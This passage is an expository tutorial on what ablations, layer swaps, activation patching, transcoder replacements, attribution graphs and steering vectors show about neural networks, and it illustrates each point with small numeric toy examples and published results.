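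Suppose a network is trained to output its input x by adding two components that each carry x, and training gives each a weight of 0.5. Removing one component after training (ablation) reduces the output to 0.5x. Retraining the network without that component raises the remaining weight to 1, so the output is x again. Ablation shows that the original network gets half its output from the component, while retraining shows that the task doesn't require it. In mediation analysis terms, ablation measures the component's effect with the other weights held fixed, and retraining measures its total effect, including the adjustments that training makes elsewhere.

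A component might help the rest of the network learn early in training and then go unused. Ablating it after training would change nothing, although a network trained without it might perform worse. Training also depends on its random starting point, so a single run may be unrepresentative. Comparing networks trained with and without the component therefore requires several runs of each.

The same distinction applies to removing facts. Guo and colleagues cite Ginart and colleagues (2019), who define unlearning as producing a model that matches one retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. An edit that makes a model assign high probability to the wrong sport doesn't meet that standard, because a model trained without data about the athlete would have no basis for favoring that answer.

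## What does an edit show when it rewires the network or replaces part of it?

Some edits change a network so much that it is clearer to treat the result as a second network. Researchers delete layers, run them in a different order, feed a late activation back into an early layer, or replace a component with a more readable one. They can measure the second network's behaviour as exactly as the first's, but what they can conclude about the first from those measurements depends on how the two networks correspond.

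### Deleting and swapping layers

Deleting a layer is a do-operation that sets the layer's update to zero, so the residual stream passes through that point unchanged. Swapping two neighbouring layers isn't a do-operation on the updates, because it changes the input each layer receives.

Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1. Layer A adds a copy of whatever it reads, and layer B always adds 3.

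| Network | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original (A, then B) | 1 + 1 + 3 | 5 |
| A deleted | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| B deleted | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Swapped (B, then A) | 1 + 3 + 4 | 8 |

In the original, B ignores what A does. The swap still raises the output by 3, because A now reads B's update, which it never does in the original. In general, if x is the stream before the two layers, and A(x) and B(x) are the updates they compute from it, then

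swapped − original = [A(x + B(x)) − A(x)] − [B(x + A(x)) − B(x)]

The first bracket is how much A would respond to B's update, which matters only in the swapped network. The second is how much B's update depends on A's in the original network. The two brackets can cancel. If the stream starts at 1, A adds a copy of the stream and B adds twice the stream, the output is 6 in either order, although B's update is 4 with A's update and 2 without it. An edge edit measures the second bracket alone by removing A's update from B's input while leaving it in the stream for later layers.

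In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared deleting a layer with swapping two neighbouring layers at the same place. They tested five families of language models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Edits to the middle layers did the least damage, and swapping layers there was less harmful than deleting one.

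The first layer was an exception. Deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model and left the predictions spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had earlier found that only the first layer was crucial. It cites a 2016 study by Veit and colleagues with similar results in image networks that have residual connections. Image networks without these connections failed when a layer was deleted, which makes sense because the signal had no way around the deleted layer.

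The deletion results are facts about the original networks, which usually predict as well as before when a middle layer's update is set to zero. The layer may still contribute to the intact network's predictions, since later layers can compensate when it is missing. Lad and colleagues point out that deleting the first layer leaves the rest of the network without information about the current token and also puts the network in a state unlike any that normally occurs, so the large effect of this deletion doesn't measure only the information the layer supplies.

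The swaps support a narrower conclusion. Lad and colleagues take the swaps' mild effect as a sign that some of the network's operations are commutative (their order doesn't matter), but say that this needs more experiments. Even if they are right, the layers may still depend on each other, as the example with an output of 6 shows. Lad and colleagues also averaged over many tokens, which they acknowledge could hide effects on particular kinds of token.

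### Feeding a late activation into an early layer

To complete a two-step prompt such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can identify John Lennon and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Models sometimes fail at this even when they answer each step correctly on its own. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Hopping Too Late* that the model sometimes identifies Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact about his spouse.

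They tested this idea with back-patching:

1. Run the network on the prompt and save the activation at one token in a late layer.
2. Run it on the same prompt again, overwriting the activation at that token in an earlier layer with the saved one.
3. Let the second run continue and check the answer.

Back-patching saves an activation from a late layer in one run and puts it into an earlier layer in a second run. Drawing both as a single run creates a cycle in the causal graph, but a graph with two separate runs has none, because the added arrow goes from the first run to the second. For a given prompt, the edit is an ordinary do-operation that sets an early activation to a saved value. Over many prompts, it is a soft intervention, because the saved value depends on the prompt.

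The two runs together act like a deeper network. If a 32-layer model saves the activation after layer 20 and inserts it after layer 5, the computation at that token passes through 20 layers and then through layers 6 to 32, for a total of 47. If the answer is correct, the deeper network produced it. This shows that layers 6 to 32 of the original model can produce the answer from an activation that they never receive in an ordinary run.

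Biran and colleagues tried this on six models, using questions that each model got wrong even though it could state both facts. Back-patching fixed 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token they patched. A question counted as fixed if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer, and a 40-layer model has 780 such combinations. They also report that every question the models already answered correctly stayed correct, but by the same standard, only one combination has to preserve the right answer. They say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions unless someone can choose the layers in advance.

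The successful layers do form a pattern. When Biran and colleagues patched the last token of the prompt in Llama 2 13B, the patch succeeded more often with late source layers and early target layers, as they would expect if the second step needed more time. In a smaller experiment with 46 questions, *Patchscopes* (2024) had similarly found that patching worked better on average when the target layer was no later than the source layer. In *Auto-Patching* (2025), source layers around 10 to 12 worked best when the target was five layers earlier. Accuracy rose with greater distances up to a point, then fell slightly.

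These patterns make it unlikely that the successes are all luck, but they don't establish why the original model fails. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that the early layers recall too little about the final answer, and that inserting a later activation makes this recall more likely. If so, back-patching works even if the model didn't identify Lennon too late.

A claim that the intermediate answer appears too late needs evidence from the original network. Biran and colleagues decoded that network's activations to find the layer where the intermediate answer first appeared, and they report that it was generally later for questions the model got wrong. In Llama 3 8B, the average was layer 11.9 for questions the model got wrong and 8.9 for those it got right. The difference was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the intermediate answer appeared earlier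 for questions the model got wrong. A more direct test would take an early-layer activation for "John Lennon" from a prompt that names him and insert it at the same layer of the failed run. This would supply the intermediate answer sooner without running any layer twice.

### A circuit that runs alone

Methods such as edge pruning keep a small circuit running and hold the rest of the network at fixed values, which produces a stand-alone model of the task. If this model performs well, the circuit is sufficient for the task under those conditions, but the original network may not respond to edits as the circuit does.

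For example, suppose the toy network's circuit contains only M, and a researcher fixes B at 1 in the version where Y = M × B and at 0 in the version where Y is the larger of M and B. The circuit then outputs M in both versions.

| Input x | Edit | Circuit alone | Original, Y = M × B | Original, Y = the larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | set M to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
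| 1 | set M to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The circuit matches both originals on every ordinary input, but each edit to M has the same effect in the circuit as in only one of them. An effect in an altered network is therefore evidence about the original only if someone has shown that corresponding interventions on the two networks have matching effects. Causal abstraction formalizes this requirement.

The fixed values matter too. If the researcher had fixed B at 0 in the network where Y = M × B, the circuit would have output 0 on every input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Miller and colleagues showing that circuit faithfulness scores are very sensitive to apparently minor details of the ablation.

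The most direct test is to make the same edit to a component in the circuit and in the full network, then compare the changes in output. Researchers more often ablate the circuit in the full network and check whether performance on the task drops. This tests whether the circuit is necessary for the task, but not whether it responds to edits as the full network does. The ablation may also harm other tasks nearly as much, as Li and Subramani's results showed.

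### Splicing in a reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from a list of features, and a researcher can pass the reconstruction to the rest of the network in place of the original. This is a soft intervention, because the replacement still depends on what the network computed. If performance hardly changes, the reconstruction has preserved most of what later layers need for those inputs. A drop in performance is a fact about the network with the reconstruction inserted, and may come from what the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

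A transcoder makes a larger change. It predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so splicing it in replaces the MLP's computation instead of reconstructing its result. Small errors can build up when researchers replace many layers. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model. Their largest replacement reconstructed MLP outputs with an average normalised error of about 11.5%, but the network then chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. They had excluded prompts where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so the set left out many easy cases.

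An error term can remove this discrepancy on a given input. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and its reconstruction is (2.8, 1.1). The error is (0.2, −0.1), and adding it to the reconstruction restores the original activation. If switching off one feature changes the reconstruction to (0.8, 1.1), the network receives (1, 1) with the error term and (0.8, 1.1) without it. With the error term, the activation changes by (−2, 0) from the original, entirely because of the edit.

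Adding (−2, 0) to the activation in the original network makes the same edit without splicing in the autoencoder. The effect on the output is then an effect in the original network. The autoencoder has only supplied the vector, and the interpretation of that vector still needs testing.

A recent method, described by Šekrst and Geld (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, uses ordinary English instead of a list of features. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short description, and another copy rebuilds the activation from it. In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variation in the activations. To test a description in the original network, the method's developers changed the planned rhyme in it from "rabbit" to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference.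 The model ended its line with "mouse" about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and that the description could still be wrong about what the activation does. The rhyme experiment is better evidence, because it changes the original model's behaviour as the edited description predicts. But they point out that the steering vector carries the content of that description, so in experiments of this kind the model may respond as it would to an instruction in the prompt. The result therefore doesn't establish that the original activation was a plan to write "rabbit".

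### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use a replacement model to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features lead to an output on one prompt. Their cross-layer transcoder has millions of features. Each feature reads the residual stream at a single layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the original MLP outputs with few active features.

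Because the full replacement often gives a different answer from the original, they build a local replacement model for each prompt. It replaces the MLPs with features and makes three further changes:

- It adds an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output.
- It fixes the attention patterns, which determine how much each head attends to each token, at their values from the original run.
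- It fixes the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide the stream.

With these quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is an edge of the graph. The only remaining non-linearity is the threshold at which a feature becomes active.

The local model exactly reproduces the original's activations and output on the prompt it was built for. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models share a mechanism. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, notes that the match holds only on the given input because the errors are specific to that input.

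To see what can happen after an edit, suppose an MLP outputs z² and the transcoder has learned 6z − 8. At z = 3, the MLP outputs 9 and the transcoder outputs 10, so the error term is −1. Adding this to the transcoder's output gives the local model, 6z − 9.

| z | Original | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (no edit) | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 |

The two agree exactly without an edit, nearly agree after a small one, and disagree badly after a larger one. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and departs from it further away.

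Fixing attention also removes some causal routes from the graph. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to this prediction, but not why the model attended to it. The model probably did so because the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise failed to show how the model identified the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "essentially useless" when the interesting computation happens in attention.

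The transcoder can also simplify a computation that the original network spreads over several layers. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduces them to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but only the longer one shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If they do so in the original network, the shorter graph has the wrong causal structure.

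### Testing the graph in the original network

To test whether a graph describes the original network, Ameisen and colleagues edit features in that network by changing the MLP outputs along the features' directions. They then check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Some of these predictions are almost certain to succeed. An edge from feature A to feature B is a fixed linear calculation from A's output to B's input, so when attention is held fixed, little can interfere with A's effect on B. Suppose that in the graph B also activates C, which makes some token more likely. The informative test is whether editing A changes C and the token's probability.

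On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared its effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which effects would be large. A rank correlation doesn't measure how accurately the graphs predicted the size of each effect.

Another test compared how internal activations in the local model and the original responded to corresponding changes. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, where 0 is perfect. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the responses. Claims about a feature's immediate effects are therefore better supported than claims about a long chain of effects.

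These tests also fix the original network's attention patterns at their values from the unedited run, so they measure the combined effect of two interventions, one on the features and one on attention. To find the feature's total effect in the original network, researchers would also have to let attention respond.

The case studies in *Circuit Tracing* are less strict than the measurements over whole graphs. The researchers usually edited a group of related features at once, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output. Even then, the results sometimes matched the predictions only in part. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though the model had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same reasoning,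 suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have changed the answer to 92, but the model answered 91.

*DifFRACT* (2026) applies similar tests to FLUX.1 [schnell], an image-generation model. The paper ablates one feature at a time in the original model and compares the changes in other features with the graph's predictions. It reports accuracy comparable to that of cross-layer transcoders on a language model, although the two tests aren't identical. The 86 target features came from the paper's own case studies, so they may not represent the whole model.

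Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its attribution graph includes features for Texas. When researchers suppressed these features and inserted features for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld accept that this check is partly independent of the replacement model, since a poor substitute would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original. They add that the problem is smaller but remains, because the edited features still belong to the transcoder. The experiment establishes that these changes to the original model's activations change its answer from Texas's capital to California's. The claim that the original normally reaches "Austin" through a representation of Texas also depends on how well the transcoder's features correspond to something the original computes.

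## When is editing a direction an intervention on a concept?

Replacing Texas features with California ones changed a model's answer, but the claim of interest was about Texas, not the numbers that were replaced. The same problem arises when someone adds an "honesty vector" to the residual stream and reports that honesty changed the output. The edit changes the activations exactly as the code specifies, but it may not change honesty, or it may also change other influences on the output. Philosophers studied versions of this problem before anyone steered a language model.

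### Woodward's conditions

The do-operator describes an ideal change to a model without specifying which real acts achieve it. The philosopher James Woodward proposed a specification in 2003, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as an alternative to Pearl's account. For Woodward, an act I is an intervention on X with respect to an outcome Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I causes X.
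2. While I is in force, X depends only on I and no longer on its usual causes.
3. I affects Y only through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route around X.

In the earlier examples, the pill that works by reassuring the patient violates the third condition. The experimenter who sets the barometer to match the air pressure violates the fourth, because the setting varies with a separate cause of storms.

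Philosophers call an act fat-handed if it changes X and also changes another cause of Y by a separate route, as a thick finger presses two keys at once. Whether an act is fat-handed depends on the outcome being studied. An act that changes both X and Z can still be a clean intervention on X with respect to Y if Z has no influence on Y, but it may be fat-handed with respect to another outcome that Z does influence.

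### Setting total cholesterol

In 2004, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines described a different problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know how total cholesterol affects heart disease. The total includes two kinds, LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently. Say each extra unit of LDL adds 2 points to a patient's risk score and each extra unit of HDL takes 1 point off. Raising total cholesterol by 10 units then adds 20 points if the increase is all LDL, removes 10 if it is all HDL, and adds 5 if it is half of each. Setting total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on heart disease, and Spirtes and Scheines call it an ambiguous manipulation.

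Two sound trials can raise total cholesterol by the same amount and get opposite results if one raises LDL and the other raises HDL. Experimenters can't solve this by holding LDL and HDL constant, because the two make up the total. They can only report how they changed the total, or treat LDL and HDL as the variables.

### From an activation to a concept

Overwriting an activation h meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention on h with respect to the output about as well as any act could. The code sets h, stops earlier layers from affecting it, and changes nothing else directly. The fourth condition requires the inserted value to be independent of causes of the output that bypass h. This can fail across a set of prompts if a researcher picks a different source prompt for each one, because the inserted values may then vary with those causes. Steering breaks the second condition for h,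 which still depends on earlier layers, but it can meet all four when the variable being intervened on is the strength of the added vector.

Adding a steering vector can be a surgical intervention on the activation h but a fat-handed one on honesty, meaning that it also changes other concepts that affect the output. Suppose h has two entries, the first for honesty and the second for formality. In the researcher's examples, the honest replies also happen to be more formal, so their activations average (3, 3), while those of the dishonest replies average (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference, (2, 2). If the output score is h₁ + 3h₂, adding the vector raises the score by 8 points, 2 from honesty and 6 from formality.

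Edits can also be ambiguous, as setting total cholesterol is. Suppose a classifier predicts refusals from p + q, where p indicates that a request is harmful and q that the model lacks the answer. If both start at 0, an edit can raise this "refusal" score to 2 by setting (p, q) to (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). If the model's tendency to suggest another source depends on q − p, these edits change that difference by −2, 2 and 0. Each steering vector uses one mixture of p and q, so each experiment has a definite result, but "we increased refusal" describes all three experiments and doesn't specify which result to expect.

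### What a dose-response curve establishes

Researchers often add a steering vector at several strengths and plot the output against the strength, as a drug trial plots recovery against dose. Each point on the curve shows the average effect of adding the vector at that strength and at the chosen place in the network, for prompts like those tested.

An effect that changes regularly with the strength of an edit does not by itself show that the edited direction represents a concept. If a logit equals w · h, adding αv to h changes the logit by α(w · v). The logit therefore rises with α for half of all directions v, and reversing the sign of α reverses any effect. Adding a vector aligned with the output weights for "sorry" will make apologies more likely as α grows, even if nothing in the network represents regret.

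Saying that the model represents a concept at some place is a stronger claim. Activations there must vary along the vector when the concept varies in ordinary inputs, and that variation must reflect the concept itself rather than something that accompanies it. On the usual reading, later layers must also use the variation. Joshi and colleagues hold that predicting refusals from a layer's activations shows only that refusal is decodable there. They also cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues as a case where a direction predicted accurately but didn't steer behaviour reliably.

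In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) show what good controls can add to a steering experiment. They gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words from random walks on a 16-word graph, which was either a grid or a ring. The score was the average logit of the current word's neighbours on the grid minus the average for its neighbours on the ring. Their steering vector was the average activation after grid walks minus the average after ring walks.

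Adding five times this vector to new ring prompts recovered 0.449 of the difference between the ring and grid scores, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A random vector of the same length and a vector computed after shuffling the grid and ring labels both had almost no effect. The effect therefore depends on this particular direction, which reflects real differences between the two kinds of prompt.

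The edit's strength is a reason for caution. Adding the vector once already moves the average ring activation to the average grid activation, so adding it five times goes far beyond the usual difference between the two. If the effect is proportional to strength, adding the vector once would recover only about 0.09. Grant and colleagues mention published experiments that go further, multiplying feature values by up to 15.

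Kowalyshyn and colleagues also copied whole late-layer activations from grid runs into ring runs, which transferred almost all of the preference for the grid. With the copied activations, the model favoured grid neighbours even for transitions absent from the ring prompt. They take this as evidence that the model does more than replay transitions from its context. But the long grid prompt probably contained those transitions, so the copied activations could have carried predictions that the model had made by replaying them in the grid run. Steering, which uses one vector for all prompts, was much less effective at promoting these neighbours. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both copies transitions and represents the graph's structure.

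### Two inert directions that work together

Patching along a direction requires no choice of strength, because it inserts the component the activation would have on another input. It can still mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching can change the output along a direction that combines two others, neither of which has any effect when patched alone. One, the disconnected direction, varies with the input, but later layers ignore it. The other, the dormant direction, could change the output but has the same value on every input.

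Let the activation be (a, b) and let the output equal b. One input gives (−1, 0) and another gives (1, 0), so a is disconnected and b is dormant. Patching from the second input into the first has these results:

| Part patched | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| b alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

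The two activations differ by √2 along the diagonal. The patch therefore adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The difference comes entirely from a, but the patch converts half of it into a change in b, which no input produces.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the indirect object's name. The concept was which of the two names comes first. Using distributed alignment search (DAS), they trained two directions to control the model's answer, one in the MLP's neurons and one in the residual stream, both near the end of layer 8. They scored each patch by how much it reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, as a percentage. A score above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

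| Part patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on its output. Removing those dimensions from the learned direction eliminated most of the direction's effect. In the residual stream, every direction is connected to something later, so the test there removed the part of the learned direction that doesn't affect where the main name-mover heads attend. This changed the direction's effect little.

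A direction found in the MLP after its weights were replaced with random numbers had an even stronger effect. This is strong evidence that a successful patch in the MLP doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned about names.

The same construction may explain why ROME's weight edits succeed in layers where causal tracing doesn't locate the fact. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that changed the answer to a factual prompt, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. They then showed that ROME's rank-one edits in layers 20 to 35 closely match an intervention along a single direction. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by opening a dormant route.

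### Is it an illusion?

The developers of DAS disagreed with this description. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) call these cases discoveries about distributed representations. They argue that natural activations often vary partly along directions that don't affect later layers, so a good direction can have a disconnected part too.

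Their main example is a toy network from the original paper. On input x, its hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Both sides agree that (0, 0, 1) is a good direction, since the third number carries the signal. The supposedly illusory direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along either direction gives an output of 5. The check repeats the patch using only the part of each direction that affects the output.

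| Direction | Output, full direction | Output, connected part as it stands | Output, connected part rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues report the 1.8 and conclude that the check rejects a good direction. Rescaling the connected part, as the original code does, removes this problem, although they say it would make it worse. For the good direction, the rescaled patch gives the hidden layer (1, 1.6, 1.8), and 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5.

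The supposed illusion also passes the rescaled check, so this network is not evidence for either side. The network outputs a single number, so only one direction in its hidden layer affects the output, and every connected part points along that direction. The check is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, which outputs 768 numbers. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the toy network's coordinates gives the "illusory" direction the role of the good one.

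Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The residual-stream direction changed the model's preferred name in 74.8% of cases, but the MLP direction changed it in only 4.2%, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They show that the percentage score can exaggerate an effect. For example, lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues defend the score because several components may share a task, and three effects of this size together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the factual recall results. Each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it may have captured only "return the other prompt's answer".

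When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got success rates of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both sides therefore agree on where the information is, but they differ over how to describe the MLP. In the two-dimensional example, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, −1) and an output of −1. The activation could be described as carrying two signals that always cancel, or as carrying none. Makelov and colleagues prefer the second description because every MLP between two communicating components would probably contain such a pair, and it would be surprising if all of them took part in the task.

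On either description, replacing the MLP's whole activation with its activation from the other input doesn't make the model switch names. So the success of the learned direction doesn't show that information about name order normally reaches the answer through the MLP. Grant and colleagues describe these patches as a case of divergence, because a dormant direction by definition doesn't vary between inputs. The two sides have also collaborated. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites a version of the original paper that lists Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as an author.

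### A part with more effect than the whole

A more general account comes from Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Patching along a direction d of length 1 adds (d · Δ)d to the activation, so the output changes by approximately

(d · w)(d · Δ)

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. In the example above, the two diagonals have effects of 1 and −1, which add up to 0.

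When every pair of inputs shares the same w and Δ, the most effective direction to edit lies halfway between w and Δ. If the angle between w and Δ is θ, editing along this direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of editing the whole activation. At 45° the ratio is 1.21. As θ approaches 90°, the effect of editing the whole activation shrinks to zero, but editing along the best direction still has an effect. Makelov and colleagues describe this case.

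Large angles are common. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models on 90 tasks. They patched the last position after the final layer, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, for which the formula gives a ratio of 3.3. Across all tasks, patching the direction found by DAS with its usual training objective had a larger effect than copying the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, by a factor whose median ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 across models.

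That objective keeps rewarding larger effects. Training the direction to match the effect of changing the input instead gave a median result 3% away from that effect, so the choice of objective produced most of the excess. The same comparison applies to the success case in GPT-2, where the learned residual-stream direction scored 140.7% and the whole activation scored 123.6%. That direction may well encode name order, but the extra 17 points aren't evidence that it does so more cleanly than the whole activation.

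In six smaller models, copying only the direction found by DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. At 4,300 places, copying the direction changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the same layer. Most of the effects at these 4,300 places were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input.

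### Entangled features and side effects

An edit can also disturb parts of the computation that a real change in the concept would leave alone. In one example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a movie review. At the verb in layer 10, copying the whole activation had 9% of the effect of changing the review's sentiment, while patching only the learned direction had 86%. Holding later attention patterns at their original values removed nearly all of this extra effect. The learned patch had made the last position attend more to the verb, which changing the review's sentiment doesn't do there.

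Attention played a similar role elsewhere. Across all the places tested in the six models, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the effect of copying the whole activation. If a paper reported that "setting sentiment" at the verb changed the answer, that change would therefore include a large effect of redirected attention.

The examples used to find features can also entangle them. Tasks on subject-verb agreement, for instance, may contrast "senators" with "minister", changing both the noun and its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt six such tasks so that only the number changed. Changing only the noun had no effect on average, and the learned directions still exceeded the whole by about as much, so the change of noun hadn't caused the excess. They point out that even the new pairs can't separate grammatical number from the word's plural form.

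Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in unknown ways. Under the method's assumptions, it provably recovers the features that vary, apart from their order and scale, but it can't separate features that always change together, even with more data of the same kind. Other work that Joshi and colleagues cite documents how entanglement limits what edits to single features can achieve.

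### Specificity, transfer and agreement

A specificity test checks whether an edit changes what the concept should affect and leaves other things unchanged. In the honesty example, the researcher could check whether formality also changes, and could build examples in which honest replies are informal. Comparing (2, 2) with a random vector of the same length can't replace this test. The random vector would probably have much less effect, even though most of the effect of (2, 2) comes from formality.

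Testing an edit on new inputs shows whether it depends on details of the training examples, and would have been useful for the factual directions fitted to single pairs. But an edit can pass this test and still have the problems described above, because every input can share the same disconnected and dormant directions. Makelov and colleagues found that their MLP direction still had its effect on new names, objects and sentence templates. Tanyel and Ayvaz likewise found that learned directions had a larger effect than the whole activation on new templates in all 13 cases of the two-name task.

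Ambiguity about how an edit sets a concept matters less when different ways of setting it have the same effect. If raising total cholesterol through LDL and through HDL had the same effect on some outcome, the difference between them wouldn't matter for that outcome. For name order in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found a second direction without training on the output. They calculated which change in the residual stream most shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction from DAS, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, and patching it scored 111.5%. They also found that the S-inhibition heads, which earlier work had identified as the source of the name-order information, write to the DAS direction. The MLP direction had no comparable support, since copying the MLP's whole activation didn't reproduce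 its effect.

Methods that learn from the same examples can agree because they share a confound. Two honesty vectors fitted to the same formal, honest replies may both mix honesty with formality and come out close to (2, 2). A more independent comparison would change honesty through the prompt while holding formality constant. It would then check whether steering has the same effects as the prompt change on several outcomes, including some not used to choose the vector.

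## When do edits show that a network runs a given algorithm?

An algorithm has several variables and rules that connect them. To claim that a network runs a given algorithm, a researcher has to match each variable to a part of the network, then show that edits to those parts have the same effects as the matching edits to the algorithm. Causal abstraction is a formal version of this requirement.

### Matching states and matching edits

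Treat the network as a low-level causal model and the algorithm as a high-level one. Comparing them takes two maps. The map τ translates a state of the network, meaning the values of all its activations, into a state of the algorithm. The map ω translates an edit to the network into an edit to the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every edit i that ω covers,

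τ(the network's state after i) = the algorithm's state after ω(i)

Editing the network and translating the result must therefore give the same state as translating the edit and applying it to the algorithm. If i sets only the input, the equation requires the network and the algorithm to agree on an ordinary run. Geiger and colleagues take this notion from Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) and extend it from hard interventions to any edits that obey the two laws of an intervention algebra. They also require ω to preserve inclusion, which means that if one edit sets everything another edit sets to the same values, and sets at least one more thing, the same must be true of their translations.

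Constructive abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern introduced in 2019, ties each high-level variable to a particular part of the network, which an exact transformation need not do. It assigns each variable a group of activations that doesn't overlap with any other group, and a function that computes the variable's value from those activations. Activations outside every group play no part in the algorithm.

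Geiger and colleagues prove that any such correspondence can be built using only three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. For example, if a bird is trained to peck at anything red, crimson and scarlet can be merged into one value because the bird pecks at both.

An algorithm that merges several values of a network's variable into one can match the network on every ordinary input and still give a different output after an edit. Suppose a network finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It computes a pair Y, whose entries are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ with any negative entry replaced by 0. It then adds both entries to x₁ and x₂ and outputs half the sum. Geiger and colleagues simplify Y to a yes-or-no variable, "x₁ is at least as large as x₂", and their algorithm outputs x₁ for "yes" and x₂ for "no". They present this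 as an exact abstraction, and the two agree on every ordinary input. But if we run the network on (3, 5) and set Y to (6, 0), its value on (7, 1), the network outputs (6 + 0 + 3 + 5) / 2 = 7. The same edit switches the algorithm's variable to "yes", so the algorithm outputs 3. The outputs differ because the network uses the size of the difference between the two numbers, which the simplified variable leaves out.

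### An interchange intervention by hand

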